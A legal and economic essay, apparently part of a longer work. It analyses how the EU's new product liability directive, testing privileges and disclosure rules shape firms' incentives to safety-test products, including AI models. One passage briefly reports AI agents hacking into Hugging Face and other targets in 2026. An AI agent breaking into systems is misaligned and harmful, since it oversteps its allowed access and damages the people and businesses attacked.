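The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires courts to presume that a product is defective if its maker withholds evidence or if the product breaches a safety requirement in another law. The directive sets no minimum level of testing, and leaves it to the people who write safety rules to decide how much is enough. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that first go on the market or into use after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed that date from 9 December, which many summaries still give. Member states must change their own laws to implement the directive and, apart from a few permitted choices, may not give claimants more or less protection than it does.

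A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work. Financial loss alone, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify.

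Suppose the man with kidney cancer starts using the solvent in 2027, stops in 2037 and falls ill in 2052. A claim normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, but the limit is 25 years for an injury that is slow to appear. If the period runs separately for each can, he can still claim for all but the earliest.

### Article 9 and Article 10

Under Article 9, a claimant who has offered enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The judge must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by, for example, restricting who attends a hearing. The defendant may also have to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Defendants can ask for evidence from claimants too.

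Requiring disclosure is a bigger change in much of Europe than it would be in America, where each side routinely has to hand over documents. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German claimants could previously demand comparable disclosure only in specialised areas such as antitrust and patents.

Article 10 begins by leaving the burden of proving defect, damage and causation with the claimant. Its second paragraph then gives three situations in which the court must presume a defect:

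- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that Article 9 required it to disclose.
- The claimant shows that the product does not comply with a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage he suffered.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes.

Under the third paragraph, once a claimant has established that a product is defective, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. According to the preamble, judges should decide what is typical mainly by looking at similar cases.

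The fourth paragraph covers cases that remain hard to prove after disclosure. The court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is *likely* and faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant has to argue that these difficulties exist but does not have to prove them. *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) gives the example of someone injured by an AI system, who should not have to explain how the system works.

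The fifth paragraph lets the defendant rebut all of these presumptions, but does not specify whether the defendant must persuade the court or only produce contrary evidence. The preamble describes the complexity rule as a way of helping claimants "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as a reversal in practice. The law firm, which advises manufacturers, also warns that makers of complex products will have to prove them safe before the claimant has proved a defect. That warning leaves out the claimant's duty to show that a defect is likely, a duty that matters most when nobody has tested the product.

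### A maker that hides its study

Suppose first that the solvent's maker fed it to rats, saw tumours and still has the report. If the firm refuses a court order to hand over the report, the judge must presume that the solvent is defective. Unlike in America, the man would not have to show that the firm had a culpable state of mind. In Germany he might also learn of the report from third parties such as suppliers and regulators, because the act there lets courts order them to disclose evidence. A&O Shearman notes that a third party's refusal does not create a presumption against the defendant.

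A claimant must make his claim plausible before a court will order disclosure, and the directive does not define "plausible". A manufacturer that destroyed a test report years earlier may escape the presumption of defect, because the report is no longer at its disposal and the directive contains no duty to preserve evidence. A court would then have to rely on national rules about destroyed evidence.

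Even if the court presumes a defect, causation remains a difficulty, because the maker's refusal to disclose does not identify what is wrong with the solvent. If the court presumes the defect that the man alleges, that the solvent can cause kidney cancer, then his illness is typical of that defect and the court can also presume causation. If the court presumes only that the solvent is unsafe in some way, there is no specific defect that his cancer could be typical of. It is also unclear whether a defect that the court has only presumed counts as one that he has "established". If judges answered these questions strictly, a firm could gain from hiding the report, which is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of giving firms a reason to disclose.

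### A maker that skips a required study

If a law had required the rat study before sale and the maker had not done it, the man would rely on the presumption for breach of a safety requirement. A duty to test for cancer is clearly intended to protect people from cancer. But the presumption depends on whether the *product* complies, and an untested can of solvent may be chemically identical to a tested one.

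The directive's text does not settle whether a missing study makes a product non-compliant, but the preamble gives some support to a broader reading. It treats a product as non-compliant if it lacks a legally required means of logging information about its operation, so a requirement can count even if it mainly serves to produce evidence. A missing study is different because it is an omission by the firm rather than a feature of the product. Still, where the law forbids selling a substance without the study, a court could reasonably find that the substance did not comply.

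Even if the presumption applies, a manufacturer could still put off testing until someone sues, then run the study to try to rebut it.

### A maker that skips a study nobody requires

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies to submit some toxicity data, and more of it for chemicals they make in larger amounts. It does not require a long-term cancer study for every solvent, so a solvent maker could meet all of REACH's requirements without ever running one.

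A firm that never tested its product has no test results to disclose. The directive's preamble says that a defendant may have to create new documents, but only "by compiling or classifying the available evidence". Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* describes the German draft as likewise covering testing materials and new documents that the defendant compiles from information it already controls. A firm might have to turn ten years of scattered complaints into a readable table, but it would not have to run a new animal study.

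CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025), a French law firm commentary, predicts that judges will have to separate cases with no proof of a defect, which they should dismiss, from cases in which they believe the defendant has withheld evidence. The untested solvent case belongs in the first group. Disclosure would still help the man a little, because he could ask for the solvent's composition, which would let an independent scientist begin to study it.

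The complexity rule looks more promising, since the preamble lists the link between a pharmaceutical or food product and an illness as an example of complexity. A man with no studies to cite surely faces excessive difficulties in proving his case. But he also has to show that the solvent is likely to be defective or likely to have caused his cancer, and a missing study is weak evidence of either when few manufacturers test their products.

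The effect of the word "likely" depends on each country's usual standard of proof. German courts demand near-certainty, so a claimant with a 60 percent chance of being right would ordinarily lose, but could win under this rule. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the rule gives the same claimant nothing new if "likely" means more than 50 percent. A claimant with a 30 percent chance would lose in both countries, unless judges read "likely" as a serious possibility. The complexity rule therefore helps claimants with good but inconclusive evidence, which they may lack if the firm never tested its product.

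The claimant might find evidence elsewhere. In *Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 case about a man who developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national judges to infer defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence without a scientific consensus. Several workmates with the same rare tumour might persuade a judge, but kidney cancer is common enough that a small cluster could be coincidence.

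He might also argue that the public is entitled to expect a solvent to have been tested for cancer risk, so an untested one is defective for that reason alone. The directive's definition of a defect is open enough to permit this argument. But he would still have to show that the defect caused his damage, and the lack of a study does not cause cancer. The same obstacle defeated Valentine's separate claim in California.

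The directive may make testing less attractive to a maker in this position. In countries where claimants used to have little access to company files, an unfavorable study was unlikely to reach them. A court can now order the firm to produce the study, which may give a claimant the evidence needed to show that a defect is likely. A maker that never ran the study faces neither problem unless the law required it, so the directive increases Wagner's penalty for knowledge while leaving much of the immunity for ignorance in place.

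### Evaluations that the AI Act requires

It therefore matters a great deal to AI developers which tests the law requires. The main source of these requirements is the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Under the Act, makers of "high-risk" systems must test them before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance, and must build in automatic logging. High-risk systems include safety components in products such as medical devices, and AI that employers use to choose staff.

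These duties take effect later than the liability rules. According to the National Law Review, an amending package that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market in March 2027 without the tests breaks no AI Act duty, so the omission cannot trigger the presumption on that ground. Its position is like Alcoa's before noise surveys became compulsory. Systems already on sale when the duties begin generally stay outside them until their makers significantly change the design.

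The delay to the AI Act matters less where another law already requires tests. Software that sets insulin doses needs a clinical evaluation under the EU's medical device rules either way. For many other high-risk uses, the presumption would be of little value even after 2027. For example, the directive does not compensate the harm caused by a hiring system that unfairly rejects women.

The AI Act's duties on the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, began in August 2025, and the delay to the high-risk rules does not affect them. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, to identify and reduce "systemic risks". Someone who lost family photographs in a cyberattack that such a model carried out could argue that the developer's failure to run a cyber evaluation breached a requirement meant to prevent that kind of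 damage. The argument is much weaker for someone who got bad advice about a medicine from the same model, because the duty concerns large-scale risks.

A company could raise two objections even in the cyberattack case. The first is that the duty applies to the developer's conduct, which raises the same doubt as the missing rat study. The second is that an obligation to manage systemic risk is not a *product safety* requirement. No court has yet ruled on either objection under the new directive. A mandatory evaluation of whether software can do serious harm does seem to be a safety requirement, but a claimant would be unwise to depend on a court agreeing.

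Businesses cannot sue under the directive. This rules out Hugging Face, the AI company that OpenAI's agents broke into in the summer of 2026, though an individual user who lost personal data might be able to sue. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. If the Commission found that a required evaluation was missing, claimants would have much less to prove themselves.

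### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the firm knew. A maker that never tested its solvent therefore can't use this defense if an ordinary rodent study would have revealed the danger.

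This comes close to Wagner's distinction between preventable uncertainty and uncertainty that science cannot resolve. The defendant is liable unless it proves that the uncertainty was of the second kind. But the defence only matters after the claimant has established defect and causation, where the man with kidney cancer is stuck. It also does little to reward care, since it protects a firm that never looked for an undiscoverable hazard as fully as one that spent millions looking. Careful testing helps the firm mainly as evidence that nobody could have found the hazard.

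For software, the relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, including any time it can still issue updates. If researchers develop a better test for dangerous behaviour in 2028, the developer of a model released in 2027 may no longer be able to argue that a defect was undiscoverable.

Member states may exclude the defence if their law already does, and may restrict it for particular kinds of product. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed. Germany keeps it, except for genetically engineered products.

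### Which countries have passed their laws

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Hungary did so in December 2025, and Reed Smith lists Lithuania and Croatia as following in the summer of 2026. Germany published its act on 27 October 2026. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated a week later, counts only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but the Lithuanian and German acts have official numbers, so at least four states seem to have finished.

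Other countries were still some way from adopting the new rules. The Dutch government's bill copies the directive's rules directly into the Civil Code (Rijksoverheid, *Meer bescherming en rechtszekerheid bij schade door gebrekkige producten*, 2026), but in February it still needed the approval of both chambers of parliament. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). A directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so a claimant in a country that has not yet adopted the rules has to rely on the old national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

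The national texts also differ. Finland and Sweden have proposed dropping the word "excessive" from the complexity rule, but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows that. The change would make little difference to the solvent user, because his difficulties are excessive by any standard and he needs a lower threshold for "likely" instead.

### What the withdrawn AI directive would have presumed

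In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. Businesses could have brought these claims, which would have covered some losses that product liability leaves out, including harm from discrimination where national law compensates it. The proposal contained two rebuttable presumptions.

If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. The power to order preservation would have helped in the case of the shredded report. People could also have asked for evidence before suing, whereas Article 9 applies only once a case is under way.

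The other presumption concerned the link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. Suppose a developer neglected a legal duty on accuracy, and its medical chatbot told a patient with a heart attack to stay at home. The patient would have had to prove the breach, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the advice, and prove that staying at home caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the bad advice. For high-risk systems, the developer had to have breached one of a list of AI Act duties, which included data quality, human oversight and robustness but did not include testing as a separate duty.

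Neither presumption would have applied to a developer that skipped an evaluation nobody had required, unless the claimant could first show that ordinary care called for it. The withdrawal therefore hurt claimants in such cases less than its critics suggest.

*The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) dates the formal withdrawal to the second half of 2025, when the EU was reconsidering more broadly how much it regulates. The European Parliament debated the issue again in October 2026. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members want new legislation, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, said that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI. If such an act made particular evaluations compulsory, a developer that skipped them would be in the same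 position as the solvent maker that ignored a required rat study, and the presumption in Article 10 might apply.

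## Privileges for testing compared with penalties for not testing

Lawmakers can address either of the two problems Wagner identifies, immunity for ignorance and a penalty for knowledge. A presumption against firms that don't test removes the immunity, while a testing privilege removes the penalty by preventing opponents from obtaining a firm's own safety tests or audits or using them as evidence. Many American legislatures have enacted such privileges, mainly for hospitals and for companies that check their own compliance with environmental law. Some people have since proposed them for AI developers.

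### Hospital reviews

In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to make a hospital hand over the minutes of any staff meetings about a patient's death. The patient, Frank Bredice, had died in December 1966, and his estate was suing the hospital for malpractice. The body that accredited American hospitals expected doctors to meet at least monthly to review selected deaths, infections and mistaken diagnoses, and the doctors understood that these discussions were confidential. Judge Corcoran thought they would stop criticising each other's work if their remarks could come out in a malpractice suit. He left an exception for claimants who could show "exceptional necessity".

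Corcoran wrote that disclosure would end the discussions. That seems overstated, since a hospital that stopped holding them would have risked its accreditation. More likely, the participants would have spoken less frankly. Corcoran heard from one doctor and cited no evidence about hospitals whose minutes had been disclosed in court.

Companies argued that the same reasoning should protect any candid review of their own conduct, under what lawyers came to call the self-critical analysis privilege. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* quotes a court that agreed, reasoning that institutions have much less reason to investigate themselves if others can use the results against them. Most courts were unreceptive. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a cruise line's routine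 safety reviews, partly because companies have other reasons to carry them out, such as avoiding accidents. In *Spencer Savings Bank, SLA v. Excell Mortgage Corp* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that federal common law contains no such privilege. Lindsay and Solbakken, in *Dispelling Suspicions as to the Existence of the Self-Evaluative Privilege*, wrote that the privilege had led a "badgered existence" in the Second Circuit.

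A privilege that only some judges recognise gives a firm little reason to test. The firm has to decide years before it knows which court will hear a claim, so a careful lawyer will tell it to assume that the results will be disclosed. Wagner had the same doubt about the state-of-the-art defence.

Congress gave hospitals firmer protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can report errors and near misses to an independent patient safety organisation, which looks for patterns, and opposing parties normally cannot obtain those reports or use them in federal or state proceedings. The Act does not protect medical records or information that the hospital keeps separately for other purposes. Courts have had to decide how the Act fits with state disclosure laws. In 2004 Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see reports of harmful medical incidents,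 and in 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that the Act did not take that right away.

An injured patient can usually manage without the hospital's internal reviews, because they mostly contain colleagues' opinions about facts that the patient can learn in other ways. Bredice's estate could still ask for his medical chart, question his doctors and hire an expert to explain what had gone wrong. The man with kidney cancer would have no such substitute if a privilege covered the solvent maker's rat study. Nobody else has studied the solvent, so the privilege would hide the only evidence that it causes cancer.

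### Environmental audits

A dispute in Colorado increased support for environmental audit privileges. The brewer Coors studied emissions from its own brewery and reported that they were far higher than anyone had assumed. In response, state regulators demanded about $1 million in penalties in 1993. Industry groups said that companies would stop looking for violations if regulators penalized them for those they reported, but the regulators denied that the case would have this effect.

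Oregon passed the first audit privilege law later that year. More than 20 states followed, although Illinois repealed its law in 2005, according to the EPA list *State Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws & Self-Disclosure Laws and Policies*. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) counted 24 states with a privilege, which typically keeps the audit report from regulators, the public and the courts. It also counted 22 states with an immunity law, which waives penalties for violations that a company finds and reports, and 20 states with both.

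EPA opposed state audit privilege and immunity laws, arguing in *Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws* that some of them can hinder prosecutions and keep the public from learning about environmental harm. Under EPA's own 1995 policy, a company that finds a violation through a voluntary audit, reports it promptly and corrects it does not pay the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation, and EPA generally does not recommend prosecution. Guerrero and Innes give the deadlines as 21 days to report and 60 days to correct. EPA can still recover what the company gained by breaking the law, and the policy excludes repeat violations and serious harm. The policy does not make audit reports privileged, although EPA does not routinely ask for them. By 1999 companies had disclosed violations at more than 1,800 facilities under the policy (Stoner and Miller 1999, *National Conference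 of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*...).

The regulator learns about a leaking tank under EPA's policy but may not under a privilege law. States typically withdraw the privilege if the company fails to correct the violation, but this condition is hard to enforce because someone has to discover the leak independently before anyone can ask whether the company fixed it.

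### Whether the audit laws increased auditing

The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed environmental managers at 988 factories in more than 30 states. All the factories had major environmental permits and reported their toxic releases to EPA. The survey compared states with audit privilege or immunity laws, states with a policy like EPA's, and states with neither.

| | States with an audit law | States with an audit policy | States with neither |
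|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that audit | 78 percent | 82 percent | 80 percent |
| Factories that audited four years earlier | 74 percent | 76 percent | 73 percent |
| Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation they found | 28 percent | 29 percent | 29 percent |

Auditing grew by four percentage points in the states with audit laws and by seven in the states without them, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. In the states with audit laws, 62 percent of the managers who knew about the law thought it had made no difference to their audits, and another 27 percent thought it had made a minor difference. The laws do not seem to have reassured the factories that did not audit, since 47 percent of those in audit-law states still cited fear that regulators would get the report.

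Stoner and Miller, who reported these results, worked for EPA, which had opposed the laws for years and paid for the study, though it did not design the questions or carry out the survey. A bigger weakness is that only 41 percent of the factories responded, and those that audit may have been more willing to answer. The survey could also have missed a modest effect of the laws. If the 988 factories were split evenly between the three groups, sampling error alone could hide an increase of about four percentage points in the auditing rate.

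The survey is also only indirect evidence about product testing. An audit checks whether a factory is obeying known rules, and 90 percent of the factories said a very important reason for auditing was to measure compliance and fix violations before inspectors found them. No inspector will ask whether a solvent causes kidney cancer if no rule requires a study. About 80 percent of the factories were already auditing, so there were few left for a privilege to influence. A privilege might have more effect on tests that hardly any firm runs.

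Guerrero and Innes studied pollution rather than auditing. They compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the fifty states before and after states changed their laws, using data from 1989 to 2003 and controlling for differences between states, industries and years. Privilege laws were associated with emissions 8.1 to 15.7 percent lower, depending on the statistical model, and complete immunity laws with emissions 4.5 to 11.7 percent higher. Guerrero and Innes suggest that a privilege encourages companies to audit and so catch problems early, while complete immunity also removes much of the reason to prevent violations.

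If the two effects simply add, a state that passed both laws would have cut its emissions by only about 4 percent. The study separates the effects mainly by using the six states that had one law without the other, which is weak evidence for estimates this large. The factories reported their own emissions, and the study did not measure whether they audited more. Still, it is the best evidence that a privilege can make people safer. A survey of auditing rates does not refute it, because factories might run the same number of audits but look harder when the results are private.

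The findings on disclosure also conflict. The survey found almost no difference between states, but according to Guerrero and Innes, the economist Sarah Stafford found in 2006 that laws and policies rewarding self-reporting generally made disclosure more likely.

Stoner and Miller credit the threat of inspection instead. In 1996 EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties for violations they found and corrected, and warning that inspections would begin the next year. Twelve mills disclosed violations. EPA had no comparison group of similar mills that did not receive the letter, so we can't tell how many would have disclosed violations without it.

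### How forced disclosure can discourage testing

Wagner argued that a firm judged only by what it knew may choose not to learn about its product's risks, drawing on an economic model in Shavell (1992), *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. The model also covers a firm that pays for all the harm it does, careless or not. Such a firm will look for information whenever the search is worth its cost to society, because it keeps the whole benefit of preventing the harm. That result assumes that the firm actually pays, and the solvent's maker does not if nobody can prove causation.

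Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if the law makes disclosure mandatory, a result they called paradoxical. Testing costs nothing in their model. If sellers are free to keep quiet, buyers suspect that a silent seller has bad results. The seller with the best of the hidden results then gains by revealing it, which makes buyers more suspicious of those still silent, and this continues until every seller has tested and disclosed. If sellers must disclose whatever they know, however, buyers can infer that a silent seller has not tested, and they have no reason to think its product is worse than average.

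The buyers' suspicion works much like an adverse inference. A privilege usually prevents that inference in court, because judges generally do not let jurors hold a claim of privilege against the party that makes it. Customers can still be suspicious, but their suspicion does not help the man with kidney cancer, who needs to persuade a court.

Real tests cost money, and Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, included that cost. Suppose that a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A firm would earn 25 if customers knew it was safe, 1 if they knew it was dangerous and 9 if they did not know. If the firm has to disclose its test results, it earns 13 on average after testing, which is 4 more than if it stays ignorant. If it can hide a bad result, it earns either 25 or 9, an average of 17, so the test is worth 8. A firm whose test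 costs 6 will therefore run it only if it can keep a bad result to itself. (Customers will trust silent firms a little less once they realise this, which lowers the 9 and makes testing more attractive still.)

Some silent firms in this model are ignorant of their products' risks, so a firm with a bad result can hide among them and the chain of disclosures stops early. Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they found no simple way to tell which. Mandatory disclosure gives customers all the information that firms have, but firms then gather less of it. Voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and more good news, but the bad news stays hidden. The result also holds when firms are liable only for negligence. It no longer holds when firms compensate every injury, because customers then have no need to know the risk.

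The model is a weaker argument for privileges than it first appears. Testing in the model changes who buys the product, but the firm cannot use the result to make the product safer, which is the main reason to want solvents tested. The model also leaves out people who never chose the product, such as the residents who drank DuPont's C-8. Polinsky and Shavell note that forced disclosure would not discourage testing if the government could regulate testing perfectly. In practice, the government regulates testing narrowly. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

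### A worked example

The following example includes repairs and uses invented figures in millions of dollars. A new product has a 20 percent chance of being hazardous, in which case it will cause 100 in harm. A test costs 2 and always detects the hazard, and a repair costs 10 and removes it. If nobody has tested the product, injured people recover an average of 5 percent of their losses, because few can prove causation. If the firm's own test showed the hazard and the firm sold the product anyway, injured people recover 80 percent.

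Under the ordinary rules, selling the product untested costs the firm 1 on average, because there is a 20 percent chance of harm of 100 and people recover 5 percent of it. Testing costs 2, and the 20 percent chance of paying 10 for a repair adds another 2 on average, for a total of 4. So the firm does not test, even though spending 4 would prevent expected harm of 20.

| Rule | Sell untested | Test, and repair if hazardous | Test, and sell without repair | Firm's cheapest choice |
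|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 1 | 4 | 18 | Sell untested |
| Presumption against untested products | 16 | 4 | 18 | Test and repair |
| Testing privilege | 1 | 4 | 3 | Sell untested |
| Presumption and privilege together | 16 | 4 | 3 | Test, and sell without repair |

The presumption in the table lets people injured by an untested product recover 80 percent of their losses, as if a test had produced damaging results. Selling the product untested then costs the firm 16, so the firm tests it and makes any needed repair.

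The privilege keeps a bad result out of court, so injured people still recover only 5 percent. A firm that finds the hazard can pay 10 to repair it or expect to pay 5 in damages, so it leaves the hazard in place. Testing now costs 3 instead of 4, but that is still more than 1, so the firm does not test.

The privilege matters more if the test also has commercial value to the firm, perhaps because it helps win over a large customer. Suppose that value is 2.5. Under the ordinary rules, the net cost of testing and repairing would be 1.5, and the firm still would not test. With the privilege, the net cost of testing without repair is only 0.5, so the firm tests, learns of any hazard and sells the product anyway. The injured people are no better off than if the firm had never tested. The privilege gives managers no reason to repair the product, though they might do so out of conscience or for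 fear that an employee will leak the result.

The firm would repair the product under a privilege if the repair cost less than 5. But in that case it would pay the same for testing and repair with or without the privilege. For a new product like this one, the privilege never causes a repair that would not have happened without it.

### Background cases and products nobody can test

The presumption is less attractive once it also covers background cases. Suppose users will also suffer losses of 50 from illnesses that the product does not cause but that look like the harm it might cause. If people recover 80 percent of these losses too, selling untested costs the firm 56, which is the earlier 16 plus 40 for the background illnesses. A firm that can test for 2 will test anyway, so the higher penalty changes nothing. If no adequate test exists, the firm can only pay or withdraw the product.

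Suppose the product, which has an 80 percent chance of being safe, would earn the firm 30. It is worth selling, because its full expected harm is 20. Under the presumption, however, the firm would lose 26, so it withdraws the product. Without the background cases, it would have kept selling. This is the strongest reason to confine a presumption to preventable uncertainty. A privilege does not create this problem, because it never makes a firm pay for a harmless product.

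### Changing the assumptions

The presumption could be weaker than 80 percent because, without background cases, selling an untested product costs more than testing it once injured people recover more than 20 percent of their losses. A rule well short of a full burden shift might therefore be enough if it reliably raises recovery above that level. An adverse inference probably would not do so in an industry where few firms test.

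Under the presumption, the firm tests if the chance of a hazard is above about 3 percent. Testing is worth its cost to society above about 2 percent, so the firm makes the wrong decision only when the chance is between those two figures. Under the ordinary rules, the firm does not test, however likely the hazard is, because the expected damages of 5 for a hazardous product are less than the cost of repairing it.

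Delay is a more serious problem. At a discount rate of 7 percent, a penalty of 16 due in twenty years is worth about 4.1 today, barely more than the 4 that testing and repair cost. If the penalty is due in twenty-one years, it is worth less than 4 today, and the firm does not test. Asbestos and solvent cases can take that long, so for slow diseases the penalty may need to be larger than the harm or arrive sooner, as a regulator's fine would.

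The test may also miss hazards. Suppose a screening test costs almost nothing, catches half of the hazardous products and is enough to escape the presumption. If injured people recover only 5 percent of their losses when the test has missed the hazard, screening costs the firm 1.5, against 4 for the reliable test. The firm therefore chooses screening, and half of the expected harm remains. The cheap bacterial test in Wagner's proposal could lead to the same result.

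### Firms that cannot pay

A penalty has less effect on a firm that has little to lose. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Shavell. Suppose the firm has assets of 15. If its product is hazardous, it will face claims of 80 but can lose only 15, so selling untested costs it 3 on average even under the presumption. Testing and repair still cost 4, so it does not test. The presumption would change its decision only if its assets exceeded 20.

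Background cases reverse the result. Claims of at least 40 would then bankrupt the firm whether or not its product was hazardous. Selling without testing would cost it the full 15, so it tests. Overcompensation is wasteful when no test exists, but it gives a poor firm a reason to run a test when one is available. That only helps if the firm still exists when people fall ill. A company that sells an untested solvent for a few years and pays out its profits may have closed long before the first claim.

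Making a poor firm pay for research after the harm can bankrupt it. Cecot mentions a case in which Tonawanda Coke went bankrupt because of a $12 million study. Compulsory insurance would work better in the example, since an insurer would have to charge at least 16 to cover an untested product under the presumption but very little to cover one that the firm had tested and repaired. However, insurers may be unwilling to cover a hazard that nobody has studied. A privilege does not help with a poor firm, because the firm already expects to pay little and the privilege gives it no more reason to repair what it finds.

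### Products already in use

The case for a privilege is stronger when the product is already on the market. Suppose that a product, if hazardous, has already done 100 of harm to past users, which no repair can undo, and will do another 100 to future users. Under the ordinary rules, the firm's expected cost is 2 if it continues to sell without testing. Its expected cost is 20 if it tests and repairs, mostly because a bad result lets past users recover 80 percent of their losses, so a sensible firm would not test.

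A presumption that covers only future sales, like Wagner's, doesn't solve this. If the firm does not test, it expects to pay 16 to future users and 1 to past users, and this total of 17 is still less than the 20 that testing would cost it. Extending the presumption to past users would raise the cost of not testing to 32, so the firm would test, but the law would then penalise it for sales it made before the rule existed.

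Combining the two rules works better. If the presumption covers future sales, and a privilege keeps the test result out of claims by past users only, testing and repair cost 5. The firm therefore tests, and future users are safe. Past users recover no less than they would have without a test, since the firm would not otherwise have run one.

Past users also have another interest in the result, because people who know they have been exposed to a carcinogen can see a doctor early. A good version of this privilege would therefore make the firm publish the result but stop past users from relying on it for damages. Publication would probably still help them recover damages, since their lawyers could pay for another study. In the example, the firm goes on testing unless past users recover more than 65 percent of their losses. Such a law would be hard to defend to a past user with kidney cancer,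 who could read the study that explained his illness but not use it in court.

### Conditions on the protection

Combining a privilege for testing with a presumption against firms that don't test can leave a hazardous new product on the market. If a secret test is enough to escape the presumption, the firm pays 3 to test the product and sell it unrepaired, less than the 4 it would pay to make it safe. Any protection should therefore depend on what the firm does after the test, as most state audit privileges nominally do. Requiring publication makes this condition easier to enforce. Wagner's proposed immunity also rewards testing, but it doesn't depend on secrecy.

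EPA tried something similar with rock-crushing companies in Missouri, most of which had not run tests required by the Clean Air Act. It gave them three months to come forward, do the tests and pay a reduced penalty. Forty-five companies reported violations at 70 plants and paid about $20,000 each on average, and all of them completed the tests. EPA then pursued companies that had not come forward, and in 1997 it settled the last of those cases for about $400,000. This account comes from Stoner and Miller. EPA had no comparison group, but the result is what the example predicts when not testing is expensive and a firm has an affordable way to correct the violation. EPA had the advantage of knowing which tests were missing, because regulations specified them.

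## Untested AI capabilities

The companies that build the most capable AI models already run many safety tests that no American law spells out. Some of these are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, including harmful things such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators might give the model a practice network to attack, or ask it questions that a laboratory technician would have to answer. Developers publish some of the results in documents called system cards when they release a model. Most makers of industrial chemicals did far less testing, so it is not obvious that liability deters AI developers from testing in the way that Wagner thought it deterred chemical firms.

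### Whether fear of lawsuits deters evaluations

The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan expects AI developers to face the penalty for knowledge that Wagner described, including punitive damages. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American courts admit internal safety reports to prove what a manufacturer knew or could have foreseen. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that this penalty may discourage testing more for AI than for other dangerous products, because regulators push the makers of cars and chemicals to test and nobody does the same for AI developers. He doubts that strict liability, which makes a firm pay even if it was careful, would solve this. Juries could still punish a firm for what it knew, and the firm would have even more reason to avoid evidence that its model caused the harm.

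Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) had earlier warned in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that companies might avoid investigating or documenting risks because the records could help claimants. Neither article gives an example of an AI developer that skipped an evaluation for this reason.

There is some evidence from nearby fields. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, companies bury the findings of breach investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and predicts the same for AI. According to *The 6D effect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, companies often keep discussions of risk out of email. These practices are different from not testing at all, since a company can run an evaluation and then be careful about who writes down what the results mean.

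The evidence about AI testing suggests other reasons why firms test too little. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Large tests have become very expensive, and outside researchers often share a single connection to the model that limits how many questions they can ask. A testing privilege would not solve any of these problems, but a penalty might if it made a rushed release cost more than a late one.

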